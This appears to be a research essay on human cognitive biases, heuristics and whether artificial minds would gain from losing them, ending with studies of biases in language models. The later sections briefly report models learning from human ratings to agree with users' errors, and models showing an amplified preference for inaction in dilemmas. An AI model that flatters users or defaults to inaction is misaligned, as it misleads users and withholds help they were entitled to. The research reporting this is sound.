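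Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, measured the biases themselves in two experiments, with 243 and 238 people completing the laboratory session. Each person took a test of three biases, either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour, then took another version of the test. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already thinks), the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation, and the belief that one is less biased than others. The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure one sees), judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does. The game gave players personal feedback on their mistakes, whereas the video only explained the biases and how to avoid them.

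About four in five of these people took a third test, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. The table gives the fall in bias scores, with the effect size *d* in brackets. A *d* of 1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

| Training | Straight afterwards | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% (1.68) | 35% (1.11) |
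| Video, first experiment | 19% (0.69) | 20% (0.66) |
| Game, second experiment | 32% (1.74) | 24% (1.16) |
| Video, second experiment | 26% (1.75) | 19% (1.07) |

These effects are much larger than those in the forecasting tournaments, but they are changes in how often people gave biased answers to questions written to elicit them. A person could improve a lot on such questions without making much better decisions. There was also no untrained group for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test before. The random assignment does show that the game usually worked better than the video. The first game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it had not taught, so the players had learned more than a few specific answers. Even so, at least half of the bias remained in every group.

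Sellier et al. (2019) tried the confirmation-bias game on business students outside the laboratory. Some played it before working on a course case that resembled the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and others played it afterwards. Nobody told them that the case was part of a study. According to the abstract, reproduced in Bownds's *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (2019), the study had 290 participants, and those who had already played were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution. This is better evidence of a practical benefit, and PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* adds that the result eases the worry that training makes people abandon useful shortcuts. But it is one case in one field experiment, and who trained first depended on the course timetable.

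Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, and calls the tournament training a rare exception. Morewedge and colleagues cite earlier research showing that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge. They also cite evidence that doctors, like their patients, change their minds about a treatment when they hear its death rate instead of its survival rate. People seem to learn to avoid an error in one setting but keep making it in others.

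### Which biases shrink with ability

If a bias comes from too little memory or processing power, people with more of both should show less of it. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, the psychologists Stanovich and West (2008) looked for this pattern in seven studies, and many biases didn't show it. The abstract's list, which Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009) reproduces, includes base-rate neglect, anchoring, framing effects (choosing differently when only the wording changes), the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because one has already paid for it) and myside bias (judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side).

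Four other biases did shrink with ability in a further experiment by Stanovich and West:

- Denominator neglect, such as preferring 9 winning tickets out of 100 to 1 out of 10.
- Probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time, always guessing red is right 70% of the time, but many people guess red only 70% of the time and are right 58% of the time.
- Belief bias, or accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.
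- Matching bias in a task where people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and tend to pick the ones the rule mentions.

How much an artificial mind would gain from losing a bias depends partly on whether that bias weakens as ability rises. If it does, the bias may be a symptom of limited capacity. A machine with more capacity would then show less of it without any special repair, so an advocate who counted both the extra capacity and the missing bias would be counting the same gain twice. If the bias doesn't weaken as ability rises, it looks more like a separate fault, which someone might remove while leaving the rest of the mind alone, but which a more capable machine could also keep.

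Sotala infers that computational limits cause at least some human errors, citing earlier work by Stanovich and West in which overconfidence and hindsight bias (believing after an event that one knew it would happen) were weaker in more intelligent people. Chang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that high ability is not enough to overcome either bias. Both can be true, since a bias can shrink as ability rises without disappearing.

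One reason ability may not help is that people don't use it. A question on the Cognitive Reflection Test is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Anyone who can add could check this, so the mistake is hardly due to a lack of ability. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich conjecture that the test captures something intelligence tests miss, a tendency to avoid mental effort.

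Results from the forecasting tournaments are consistent with this. People with higher cognitive ability made better forecasts, and so did people given an hour of training, but after the first year there was no sign that the benefit of training depended on ability. The more able volunteers seem to have needed its corrections about as much as the others did.

The missing correlations with intelligence call for some caution. BPS's *What intelligence tests miss* says that they come from university samples and, for many of the classic biases, from experiments in which each person saw only one version of a problem. Students differ less in ability than the general population, which makes any correlation with ability harder to detect. Someone who sees both versions of a framing problem can notice that they are equivalent, which is probably easier for a more intelligent person. Chang and colleagues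 cite earlier studies in which more intelligent people were less prone to framing effects. The result for myside bias looks more reliable, since Stanovich et al. (2013) report that its size showed very little relation to intelligence in a wide variety of experiments.

A lack of correlation between a bias and ability also doesn't prove that the two are separable, because correlations only reveal causes that vary between people. If every human brain had the same narrow bottleneck, and that bottleneck caused a bias, clever and slow people would show the bias equally, and it would wrongly appear independent of capacity.

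### From a few judgements to a whole mind

All these experiments partly corrected a few errors in people who kept the rest. Removing every bias might improve forecasts by much more than the 10% gained from an hour of training, but only up to a limit, because some events are unpredictable even to an ideal reasoner. Biases can also offset each other, so removing one can make decisions worse. Morewedge and colleagues mention evidence that smokers overestimate the dangers of smoking. If so, correcting that belief might lead them to smoke more.

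The gain could also be larger than the experiments suggest, because they mostly score one judgement at a time. Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. A mind that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of such projects. At 98% it will finish 67%. Improving each step by three percentage points, a change a psychologist might barely detect, nearly doubles the number of successes.

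The evidence makes it likely that a mind with human biases would do better at some tasks if it lost them. We can only guess whether it would surpass the best humans overall, because nobody has observed a mind with human abilities and no human biases.

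## Biases as savings in a limited mind

Removing a bias could make a mind worse, because many of the simple rules that psychologists blame for human errors may be good ways to manage with too little data, time or computing power. Nobody has complete evidence or unlimited time to think. A shopper who carefully compared every tin of tomatoes, for example, would have less time for the rest of the shopping.

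People usually defend mental shortcuts by saying that they give up a little accuracy to save a lot of effort. Saving effort matters less to a machine with very fast hardware. But the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a stronger claim, that a simple rule can be more accurate than a full calculation even when thinking takes no effort. If he is right, a machine might lose accuracy by giving up some human shortcuts, however fast it was.

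### Deciding on one good reason

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested a simple rule on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule, Take the Best, uses cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population. Each cue has a validity, meaning how often it picks the right city when it favours one over the other. For example, if one city has a football team in the top German league and the other doesn't, the city with the team is larger 87% of the time. A person who follows the rule takes these steps:

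1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess. If you recognise both, go on.
2. Recall what you know about both cities on the cue with the highest validity.
3. Check whether the cue separates them. It does if you know that one city has the feature and you don't know that the other has it.
4. If it separates them, stop looking. If not, go back to step 2 with the next cue.
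5. Choose the city that the cue favours, or guess if you have run out of cues.

Suppose you are comparing Munich with Heidelberg. The most valid cue is whether a city is the national capital, and you know that neither is. The next is whether it has hosted a major exposition, and you don't know that for either city. Then you remember that Munich has a top football team and Heidelberg doesn't, so you choose Munich. You never consider Heidelberg's university or anything else in its favour, and no amount of such evidence could change your answer. By the usual standards of rational inference, this is a serious fault, because you ignored relevant evidence you already had.

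Gigerenzer and Goldstein then tested Take the Best against five methods that use all the evidence, which colleagues in statistics and economics had suggested. The most sophisticated was multiple regression, a standard statistical technique that finds the cue weights that best fit the known populations and allows for overlap between cues. The questions covered all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and there were nine cues. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about them. There were 500 simulated people for each of the 504 combinations of recognition and knowledge, so each method gave about 858 million answers.

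| Method | How it chooses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take the Best | First cue that separates the cities | 65.8% |
| Weighted tallying | Adds up favourable cues, weighted by validity | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | Uses the weights that best fit the populations | 65.7% |
| Tallying | Counts favourable cues | 65.6% |
| Weighted linear model | Favourable minus unfavourable cues, weighted by validity | 62.3% |
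| Unit-weight linear model | Favourable minus unfavourable cues | 62.1% |

Take the Best tied for first place, though most people would have expected it to lose. It needed an average of 5.9 pieces of information per question, while the other methods used all 20. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call the result an existence proof that a method can do well in a real environment without meeting the classical standards of rationality. But we can't infer from one case that most human shortcuts are this good.

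### How fair the contest was

One reader of *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, a forum post that summarises the 1996 contest, was suspicious because such a contest would be easy to rig. Somebody can find a problem that suits any rule, however silly, and the contest used only one problem.

The details give some support to this complaint. The two linear models did badly because they sometimes chose a city the simulated person had never heard of over one the person recognised. This happened because most cities have more unfavourable cues than favourable ones. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these models choose the recognised city, the difference disappeared. The problem also seems to have required little knowledge of which cues were best. A version of Take the Best that tried the cues in random order still got 64.7% right, only about one percentage point less than the original.

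They also discovered by accident that the set-up can easily favour one rule. In an early run, they paired the largest city with all the others, then the second largest, and so on. A variant that starts with whichever cue settled the previous question beat every other rule by about 10 percentage points, because the cues that had just favoured a large city were likely to favour it again. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pairs.

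However, the contest gave an advantage to multiple regression, which used the true populations to calculate its weights. Predicting cases that a method has not seen is much harder. Researchers test this by cross-validation, fitting a method to one part of the data and scoring it on another.

Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, report such tests on 20 data sets, including one on which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression fitted the known cases better than Take the Best but predicted new ones less accurately. Take the Best used an average of 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7. Even plain tallying predicted new cases better than regression.

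*Fast and Frugal Heuristics* (Bishop, 2006) gives figures for a comparison on 20 data sets that included a stronger competing method, a Bayesian network. This method models how the cues and the answer depend on each other and uses the rules of probability to update its predictions.

| Method | Cases it was fitted to | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Take the Best | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |
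| Bayesian network | 79% | 74% |

The simple rule, Take the Best, beat one complicated method and lost to another. Bishop warns that the gaps are larger than they look, because guessing alone gets half of these questions right. Take the Best scores 21 points above guessing and the network scores 24 above, so the simple rule's advantage over guessing is about an eighth smaller than the network's.

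In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues tested Take the Best on the city problem against other strong rivals, including a neural network. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, it matched or beat all of them when the methods learned from no more than 40% of the cities, but lost when they learned from more. Brighton later found that the test had included the cities used for training, which favours methods that memorise. When he repeated it with proper cross-validation, Take the Best beat the rivals however many cities the methods learned from. Those rivals didn't include a Bayesian network, which in Bishop's figures gets 74% of new city questions right, compared with 72% for Take the Best.

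There is good evidence that a very simple rule can compete with much more elaborate ones, but the evidence that simple rules are generally best is poor. Bishop also doubts that people reliably know which shortcut to use when, and calls the evidence that they naturally use these particular shortcuts real but spotty. A mind with excellent shortcuts might still make many mistakes by using them in the wrong situations. An artificial mind could then gain by choosing its shortcuts better, without giving any of them up.

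### When knowing less helps

People who use Take the Best can also do worse as they learn more. Bishop reports an experiment in which students had to say whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger. American students were right 62% of the time, and German students were right every time. The Germans were less likely to have heard of San Antonio, so they could use recognition as a clue.

The arithmetic is simple for someone who knows no facts about any city except whether they have heard of it. If this person recognises half of the cities, about half of all pairs will contain exactly one familiar name. In the simulation, the familiar city is the larger one in 80% of those pairs. The person has to guess at the rest, so the expected score is

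0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

If they then learned the names of all the other cities, they would recognise both cities in every pair and fall to 50%.

Well-informed people are at a disadvantage because they can no longer tell which names everyone knows, but a machine that had read everything could count how often each city was mentioned. Those counts carry the same information as recognition, in a finer form. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite work in which some forgetting improves inference, but a machine with a complete record could probably get the same benefit by ignoring what a human would have forgotten.

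### Why a simpler method can predict better

There is a standard explanation in statistics for why a method that ignores evidence can make better predictions. Imagine giving the same method many different samples of data and collecting its estimates. Its statistical bias is the distance between the average of those estimates and the truth. Its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average from one sample to the next. If we score each prediction by the square of its error, then

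expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is whatever nobody could have predicted.

Flexible methods usually have low bias, because they can represent almost any pattern, but high variance, because they also fit chance patterns in the sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Curves with more adjustable terms fitted the sample better, but fairly simple curves predicted other days best, and even simpler ones did worse. In a second example, they generated data from a known curve and added random noise. A curve too simple to match the true one predicted better than a very flexible curve that could have matched it exactly.

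Take two methods, and leave out the noise because it is the same for both. Method A has no bias and a variance of 9. Method B has a bias of 2 and a variance of 3. If variance falls in proportion to the amount of data, which is a common approximation, we get the following errors:

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance with ten times the data | Error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
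| A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 4.3 |

With the original data, the biased method is better, and switching to A to remove the bias would increase the error from 7 to 9. With one and a half times as much data, both methods have an error of 6. With ten times as much, A is much better. So whether the same bias is worth removing depends on how much data the mind has seen.

An artificial mind that could read millions of documents would often be in A's favourable position. But some data are scarce for everyone. There have been few world wars and pandemics, and more computing power won't create more past cases to learn from. On questions like those, even a very capable mind might do best with a method it knows to be biased.

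### Two meanings of bias

This does not show that human biases in general are useful. Statistical bias is a property of a method averaged over many possible samples, whereas a cognitive bias is a departure from a standard such as logic, and either can occur without the other.

Take the Best breaks a common rule of rational inference, that one should use all the available evidence, yet it need not have much statistical bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that accounts for overlap between cues when ordering them. They used two artificial environments whose true patterns they knew, so they could calculate bias and variance separately. Take the Best did better in one environment and worse in the other, where the cues were unrelated to each other. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both. The heuristic's success therefore depends on ignoring details that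 it can't estimate reliably, and hardly at all on statistical bias.

Some cognitive biases, however, do not reduce variance. In the medical example in the previous section, the doctor knows exactly how common the disease is, so ignoring the base rate discards accurate information without avoiding an unreliable estimate. Giving the base rate little weight would make more sense if the doctor had to estimate it from five previous patients.

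### The cost of thinking

Even with plenty of data, a mind has to decide how long to think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat this as an optimisation problem. From all the procedures that a particular brain can carry out, the best one is whichever has the highest value of

expected value of the result − expected cost of the computation

Thinking takes time and attention that the mind could have spent on something else. Working out how much thought to give each decision would take still more of both. The theory is that people don't have to do this because evolution and learning have already solved the problem, at least approximately, and left them with rules that take little effort to use.

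This could explain anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the first number they thought of. Suppose your first guess is off by 20, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and the effort of each adjustment is as bad as an error of 2. After three adjustments, the remaining error is 2.5 and the effort counts for 6, which makes a total of 8.5. The total would be 9 after two adjustments and 9.25 after four. Stopping at three is therefore best, but it leaves your estimate biased towards your first guess.

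If a computer could make each adjustment with a tenth of the resources, the best number of adjustments would be six, leaving an error of about 0.3. The bias would be much smaller, but the best policy would still stop short of the exact answer. The numbers are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever thinking uses resources and further thought brings smaller and smaller gains. Some problems are also far too large for any computer to solve exactly. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that a perfect strategy for chess exists but that no computer or person can find it, so chess programs need shortcuts too.

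Lieder and Griffiths describe a similar explanation for probability matching, the habit of choosing an option only as often as it pays off. People would behave this way if they imagined a single outcome before each choice and acted on it. In the model they cite, one imagined outcome is enough when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. Imagining more outcomes becomes worthwhile when the stakes rise, and experiments have found that people move towards always choosing the better option when they can earn more money.

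They even suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from the best use of limited resources. Many familiar biases would then no longer count as flaws, and removing the real ones would by definition improve a mind with the same resources. But this would only reword the argument, because the advocate would then have to show that humans have many biases in the new sense.

It is unclear how many they have. In one set of planning experiments that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent. That leaves some room for improvement, but not much. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how well people use their resources in general. They also acknowledge that, under the method, a researcher who is free to invent limits on the brain can make almost any mistake look like a sensible response to them. Measuring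 those limits independently would guard against this, but is difficult.

The theory gives a reason to expect large errors in some subjects. Evolution and learning can improve only the ways of thinking that affect survival or reward. Lieder and Griffiths mention that mistaken beliefs about astronomy and philosophy may have few practical consequences, so a mind that used its resources well would put little effort into these subjects and often be wrong about them. Designing artificial minds presumably never mattered to our ancestors either, so an AI might have more to gain from better reasoning in AI research than in judging distances or catching a ball.

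### What evolution could not fix

A defender of the argument from flaws can accept all of this and still say that the human brain makes far from the best possible use of its resources. A comment on *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* lists three reasons for thinking so from *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's work on how to judge proposals for enhancing human beings.

They call one reason changed tradeoffs. Evolution fitted the brain to an environment that no longer exists, so a compromise that was once sensible may now be a bad one. A hunter-gatherer who judged a danger by how easily examples came to mind drew on events nearby, but a modern person who does the same draws on news from the whole world and ends up afraid of flying. The commenter adds that accurate information is now much easier to get, but that using it takes careful analysis. Another reader thinks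 people overstate how much has changed. A third suggests that civilisation has made some things easier for our brains, since people invented writing partly to make up for the brain's weaknesses.

For an artificial mind the trade-offs have changed even more. It may have a reliable memory and fast arithmetic, and it doesn't need to find food while it thinks. A shortcut that suited a brain could easily be wrong for a computer facing the same problem.

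Value discordance means that evolution's standard of success differs from ours. Examples include Yudkowsky's misoptimizations, such as the taste for chocolate over lettuce, and the overconfidence that Sotala thinks helps people recruit allies. Such a trait can serve its original purpose almost perfectly and still be a fault from the point of view of the person who has it.

Finally, evolutionary restrictions are improvements that natural selection can't reach, like new uses for the spare words in Yudkowsky's example of the genetic code. The psychologist Gary Marcus developed this idea in his book *Kluge* (2008). A kluge is a clumsy solution patched together from whatever was available, and Marcus thinks the human mind contains many, including unreliable memory and a tendency towards irrational beliefs. He argues that evolution tends to favour genes with immediate advantages over those with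 long-term value.

Marcus's and Gigerenzer's views are easier to reconcile than they may seem. A kluge can work well most of the time, and a rule that suits the brain we have may do badly compared with the rules a better brain could use. Lieder and Griffiths first ask whether people make the best use of their limited capacities, and then ask separately whether evolution should have given them better ones. Someone who thinks people do very well with what they have could still agree with Marcus that human memory should have been better.

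Anyone who wants to delete a human trait from an artificial mind can use the three reasons as a test. They should be able to say what has changed since the trait evolved, whose purposes it serves, or why evolution could not have removed it. If they can't answer any of these questions, the trait may serve a function they haven't noticed.

### Adding biases on purpose

Machines that learn from human writing may pick up human biases unintentionally, but in *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) propose building some in deliberately. They observe that people learn from far less data than machines do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on text that would take 5,000 years of continuous speech to say. Fabi and Hagendorff suspect that biases helped humans succeed with little data and small brains.

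They start from a sound principle in machine learning, that every learner needs an inductive bias. This is an assumption that favors some explanations of the data over others, for example that similar cases usually belong together. A mind with no bias of this kind could only repeat what it had already seen, because countless rules fit the same examples but give different predictions for the next one.

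A learning system needs some inductive biases, such as a preference for simple explanations, but it doesn't follow that it needs human ones, such as a preference for explanations that flatter the person who thought of them. Fabi and Hagendorff expect human-like biases to help most when data are scarce or the world is changing, because a system that relies on a mass of old data may be slow to adapt. They cite work in which simple rules outperformed more complex models at predicting outbreaks of infectious disease. However, they call their ideas tentative and don't provide a technical design. They also concede that biases probably wouldn't help a machine with nearly unlimited computing power on a fixed task where nothing new happens.

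That concession applies to the conditions in which an artificial mind would have the greatest advantage over a human one. It suggests that the value of human biases to a machine will depend on how closely its circumstances resemble a human's.

### Which biases a mind could lose at a gain

A bias is worth removing if it never saved anything or if the mind no longer needs the saving. Base-rate neglect is probably a good candidate for removal in a machine when the base rate is known. Lieder and Griffiths report a model in which people neglect base rates because their attention is limited, which may justify the neglect in a busy person. For a computer, the correction takes a few multiplications and a division, and the medical example shows how much it can improve accuracy.

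Anchoring and probability matching are different, if the explanations above are right. A machine could reduce both by thinking for longer, but unless it had more computing power than a brain, this would leave it less time for everything else. Stanovich and West found that probability matching is weaker in more able people, which fits this explanation well. They found no link between anchoring and ability, which fits less well, so perhaps some anchoring is an ordinary mistake.

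The sunk-cost effect is hard to explain as a way to save effort, because ignoring what you have already spent takes less work than keeping track of it. It may help people keep their commitments, but a mind that could commit in some other way would have little use for it. Myside bias looks even more like a removable fault. A reader of *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* points out that guessing which of two foreign cities is larger is very different from guessing which of two children is smarter when one of them is your own. A lack of time or data doesn't explain why parents get the second question wrong, and many would work hard to defend their answer.

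So the best candidates for removal are biases that protect a person's self-image or allegiances, and biases that avoid a calculation that now takes almost no computing power. Shortcuts that make up for scarce data should stay until the data arrive, and a mind that faces new problems will always need some of them. In the toy model, this means that part of the 20% that humans lose to flaws can't be recovered at a capacity of 100. A faithful copy of a human brain that lost only its useless biases would end up between 80 and 100, and one that lost all its biases could end up below 80.

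## Whether an artificial mind inherits human flaws

How many human biases an artificial mind starts with depends largely on how people build it. Of the four main methods, only training on human text has produced systems that researchers can test for a wide range of human biases.

### What each method passes on

Whole-brain emulation passes on nearly everything, including memories, loyalties and habits of thought. The copy might escape faults that depend on the body, such as poor judgement from hunger, if the programmers left out the chemistry behind them. Fabi and Hagendorff note that machines need not share human limits on time, computing power and communication. An emulation on a fast computer could escape all three limits but still jump to conclusions, because it would keep the habits of a brain that had lived under them. An imperfect scan could also add faults the person never had.

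A program that people write by hand contains their assumptions. Suppose several doctors supply the rules for a diagnosis program, and all of them forget how rare one disease is. The program will diagnose that disease too often. But it has inherited only that mistake, not the doctors' tendency to overlook how rare a disease is, so if they supply the right figures for the next disease, the program will use the right figures too. Assumptions are harder to spot in a program that learns. As Fabi and Hagendorff explain, the designer usually decides in advance which explanations a learning program can choose from. A designer who assumes that effects are proportional to their causes may build a program that can never learn that some are not.

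In artificial evolution, researchers vary a large number of programs, keep those that score best on some test, and repeat. Like natural selection, this process works without foresight, so we should expect it to produce clumsy compromises too, though not necessarily human ones. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately, but only the vertebrate eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. But separate evolutionary processes may also arrive at the same shortcut if it is a good one. A mind that evolved among rivals, with little data, might well become overconfident for the same reasons people did. Nobody has evolved a human-level mind on a computer, so we can only guess which flaws one would have.

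A language model may inherit human flaws because people wrote most of the text it learns from and also judge its answers. Its hardware and learning procedure are very unlike a brain's, so it might have unfamiliar faults too.

### How a bias can enter a language model

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and a bias can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, explain that the model therefore reproduces common patterns of word use, including ones that reflect a bias nobody has stated. If male names appear near the word "philosopher" more often than female names do, the model will tend to describe philosophers as men, even if no author wrote that they are. Word patterns also reflect how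 people picture maps and numbers, including their mistakes.

In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests with good answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) points out that people wrote many of these answers, which often involve reasoning and decisions and so may contain human mistakes.

Developers may then use people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to give more of the kind people like. This can give the model a bias that no rater has, if the raters prefer answers that show it. For example, if people enjoy hearing that they are right, the model will learn to agree with them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) mentions this as an early explanation for why models go along with users' errors.

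*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models at different stages of training, testing for several biases, including the certainty effect. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When both chances are divided by four, giving a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, they tend to prefer the larger prize. By the standard theory of rational choice, this division should not change which option a person prefers.

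The bias score is the share of cases in which a model picks a particular answer when the bias's trigger is present, minus the share when it is absent. If a model picks that answer 90% of the time with the trigger and 70% without it, the score is 0.20. A negative score means the trigger pushed the model in the opposite direction to people. The table gives the scores for three models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The decoy effect occurs when adding a third product that is clearly worse than one of the other two draws people towards that better product.

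| Bias | Pretraining only | With instruction tuning | With instruction tuning and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Decoy effect, dearer product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

Most of the increase in belief bias came with instruction tuning, but the certainty effect increased most in the model that had also learned from human ratings. This suggests that ratings can strengthen a bias, though that model and the instruction-tuned one may differ in other ways. The pretrained model's scores of zero don't show that it reasoned well, because a model that guessed at random would also score zero. Pretrained models also tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers had to infer their choices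 from the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers.

### Swapping the training data

Tuning might create a bias, or it might bring out one that the model had already acquired in pretraining. To find out which, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) swapped the instruction data of two models whose training data are public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's usual instruction data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on each dataset three times, varying the order of the examples and some of the starting weights, which gave them 12 tuned models. They then measured 32 biases in each model and treated its scores as a profile.

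If biases come from the instruction data, two models trained on the same data should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, versions of the same pretrained model should have similar biases regardless of later training. The researchers scored each way of grouping the models from −1 to 1, with higher scores for tighter and more separate groups. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and grouping at random 0.014.

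Belief bias on valid arguments is a clear example. The original tuning had raised T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions of T5 still had positive scores and most versions of OLMo still had negative ones. Pretraining also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

These results make pretraining the more likely main source, but a score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a lot. When the researchers compared the models scenario by scenario, the instruction data also had a detectable effect. T5 and OLMo have different architectures, which may account for some of the apparent effect of pretraining. To save money, the researchers used a cheaper form of tuning and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have weakened the effect of the instruction data. They did not test human ratings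 separately.

The two papers by Itzhak and his co-authors are compatible if pretraining gives a model tendencies that hardly affect its answers until tuning brings them out. That would make a model without human biases harder to build, because pretraining text is much harder to replace than a set of example answers.

### Human biases that models reproduce

In 2023, Suri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 anchored its estimates and avoided losses much as people do, according to Avena and colleagues. The same year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found that errors on classic tests became rarer as OpenAI's models grew, and that GPT-4 got over 90% right.

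In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven newer models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 30 questions about business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each question had a neutral version and a version with something irrelevant added, such as a number that might act as an anchor. The models picked from 7 or 11 numbered options, usually ten times for each version. The score is the change in the average answer as a fraction of the scale, and is positive if the answer moved in the direction psychologists expect in people.

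All seven models showed anchoring, with scores from 0.11 to 0.20. The average was 0.163, a shift of about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. Kraishan did not test people on the same questions, so we know only that the models erred in the same direction as people, not whether they erred as much. Kraishan also cites a broader test of eight biases by Knipper and colleagues, in which 18% to 57% of answers were consistent with a bias.

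Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared models with the majority answers of people in earlier experiments. They put 16 questions to 12 models, all of them now several generations old. Six questions were about preferences, such as this pair:

- You have received $1,000. Would you rather have another $500 for certain, or an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing?
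- You have received $2,000. Would you rather lose $500 for certain, or have an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing?

Both questions offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second. On the six preference questions, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave one human-like answer, while the newer Claude 3 Haiku gave three and the larger Claude 3 Opus gave four. The more capable models answered more like people and less rationally. Bini and colleagues conjecture that this is partly because advanced models rely more on human ratings, but didn't test the idea.

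Language models sometimes show a human bias more strongly than people do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares the responses of several language models and 285 people representative of the US population to 22 dilemmas. In 13 of them a moral rule conflicted with the best overall outcome, and in the other 9 self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the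 time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

It's debatable whether omission bias is a flaw. Dentella and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. They argue that staying on course is no more neutral than turning, so correcting a car's preference for inaction means choosing a moral standard. Advocates who call omission bias a flaw that a machine should lose have to defend such a standard first.

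### Human biases that weaken or disappear

Bini and colleagues found the opposite trend in ten questions about beliefs, each of which has a rational answer under probability theory. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash gave five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. The researchers also asked some of the models to predict the next values of a random series. The smaller models, like people, expected unusually high or low values to persist for longer than they do, while the larger ones judged this more accurately. The researchers suggest, again as a conjecture, that models with more data and computing power are better at working out what is statistically true.

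In Kraishan's test, anchoring was the only one of the six biases to appear in the human direction.

| Bias | Average score | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | Human, in all seven models |
| Availability (judging by what comes to mind easily) | −0.035 | No reliable effect |
| Escalation of commitment (the sunk-cost effect) | −0.070 | Opposite, in all seven models |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | Opposite, in all seven models |
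| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite, in all seven models |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite, in all seven models |

The study asked only five questions about each bias, and framing is the one reversal that passes a strict statistical test. Loss aversion has a larger score, but results varied widely across its five questions. Kraishan also notes that someone who chose the option with the highest expected value would produce this reversal, so it may not be an error. The answers on commitment and confirmation may come from training that slightly overcorrects for these well-known mistakes. Kraishan suggests an explanation of this kind but says the data don't establish it.

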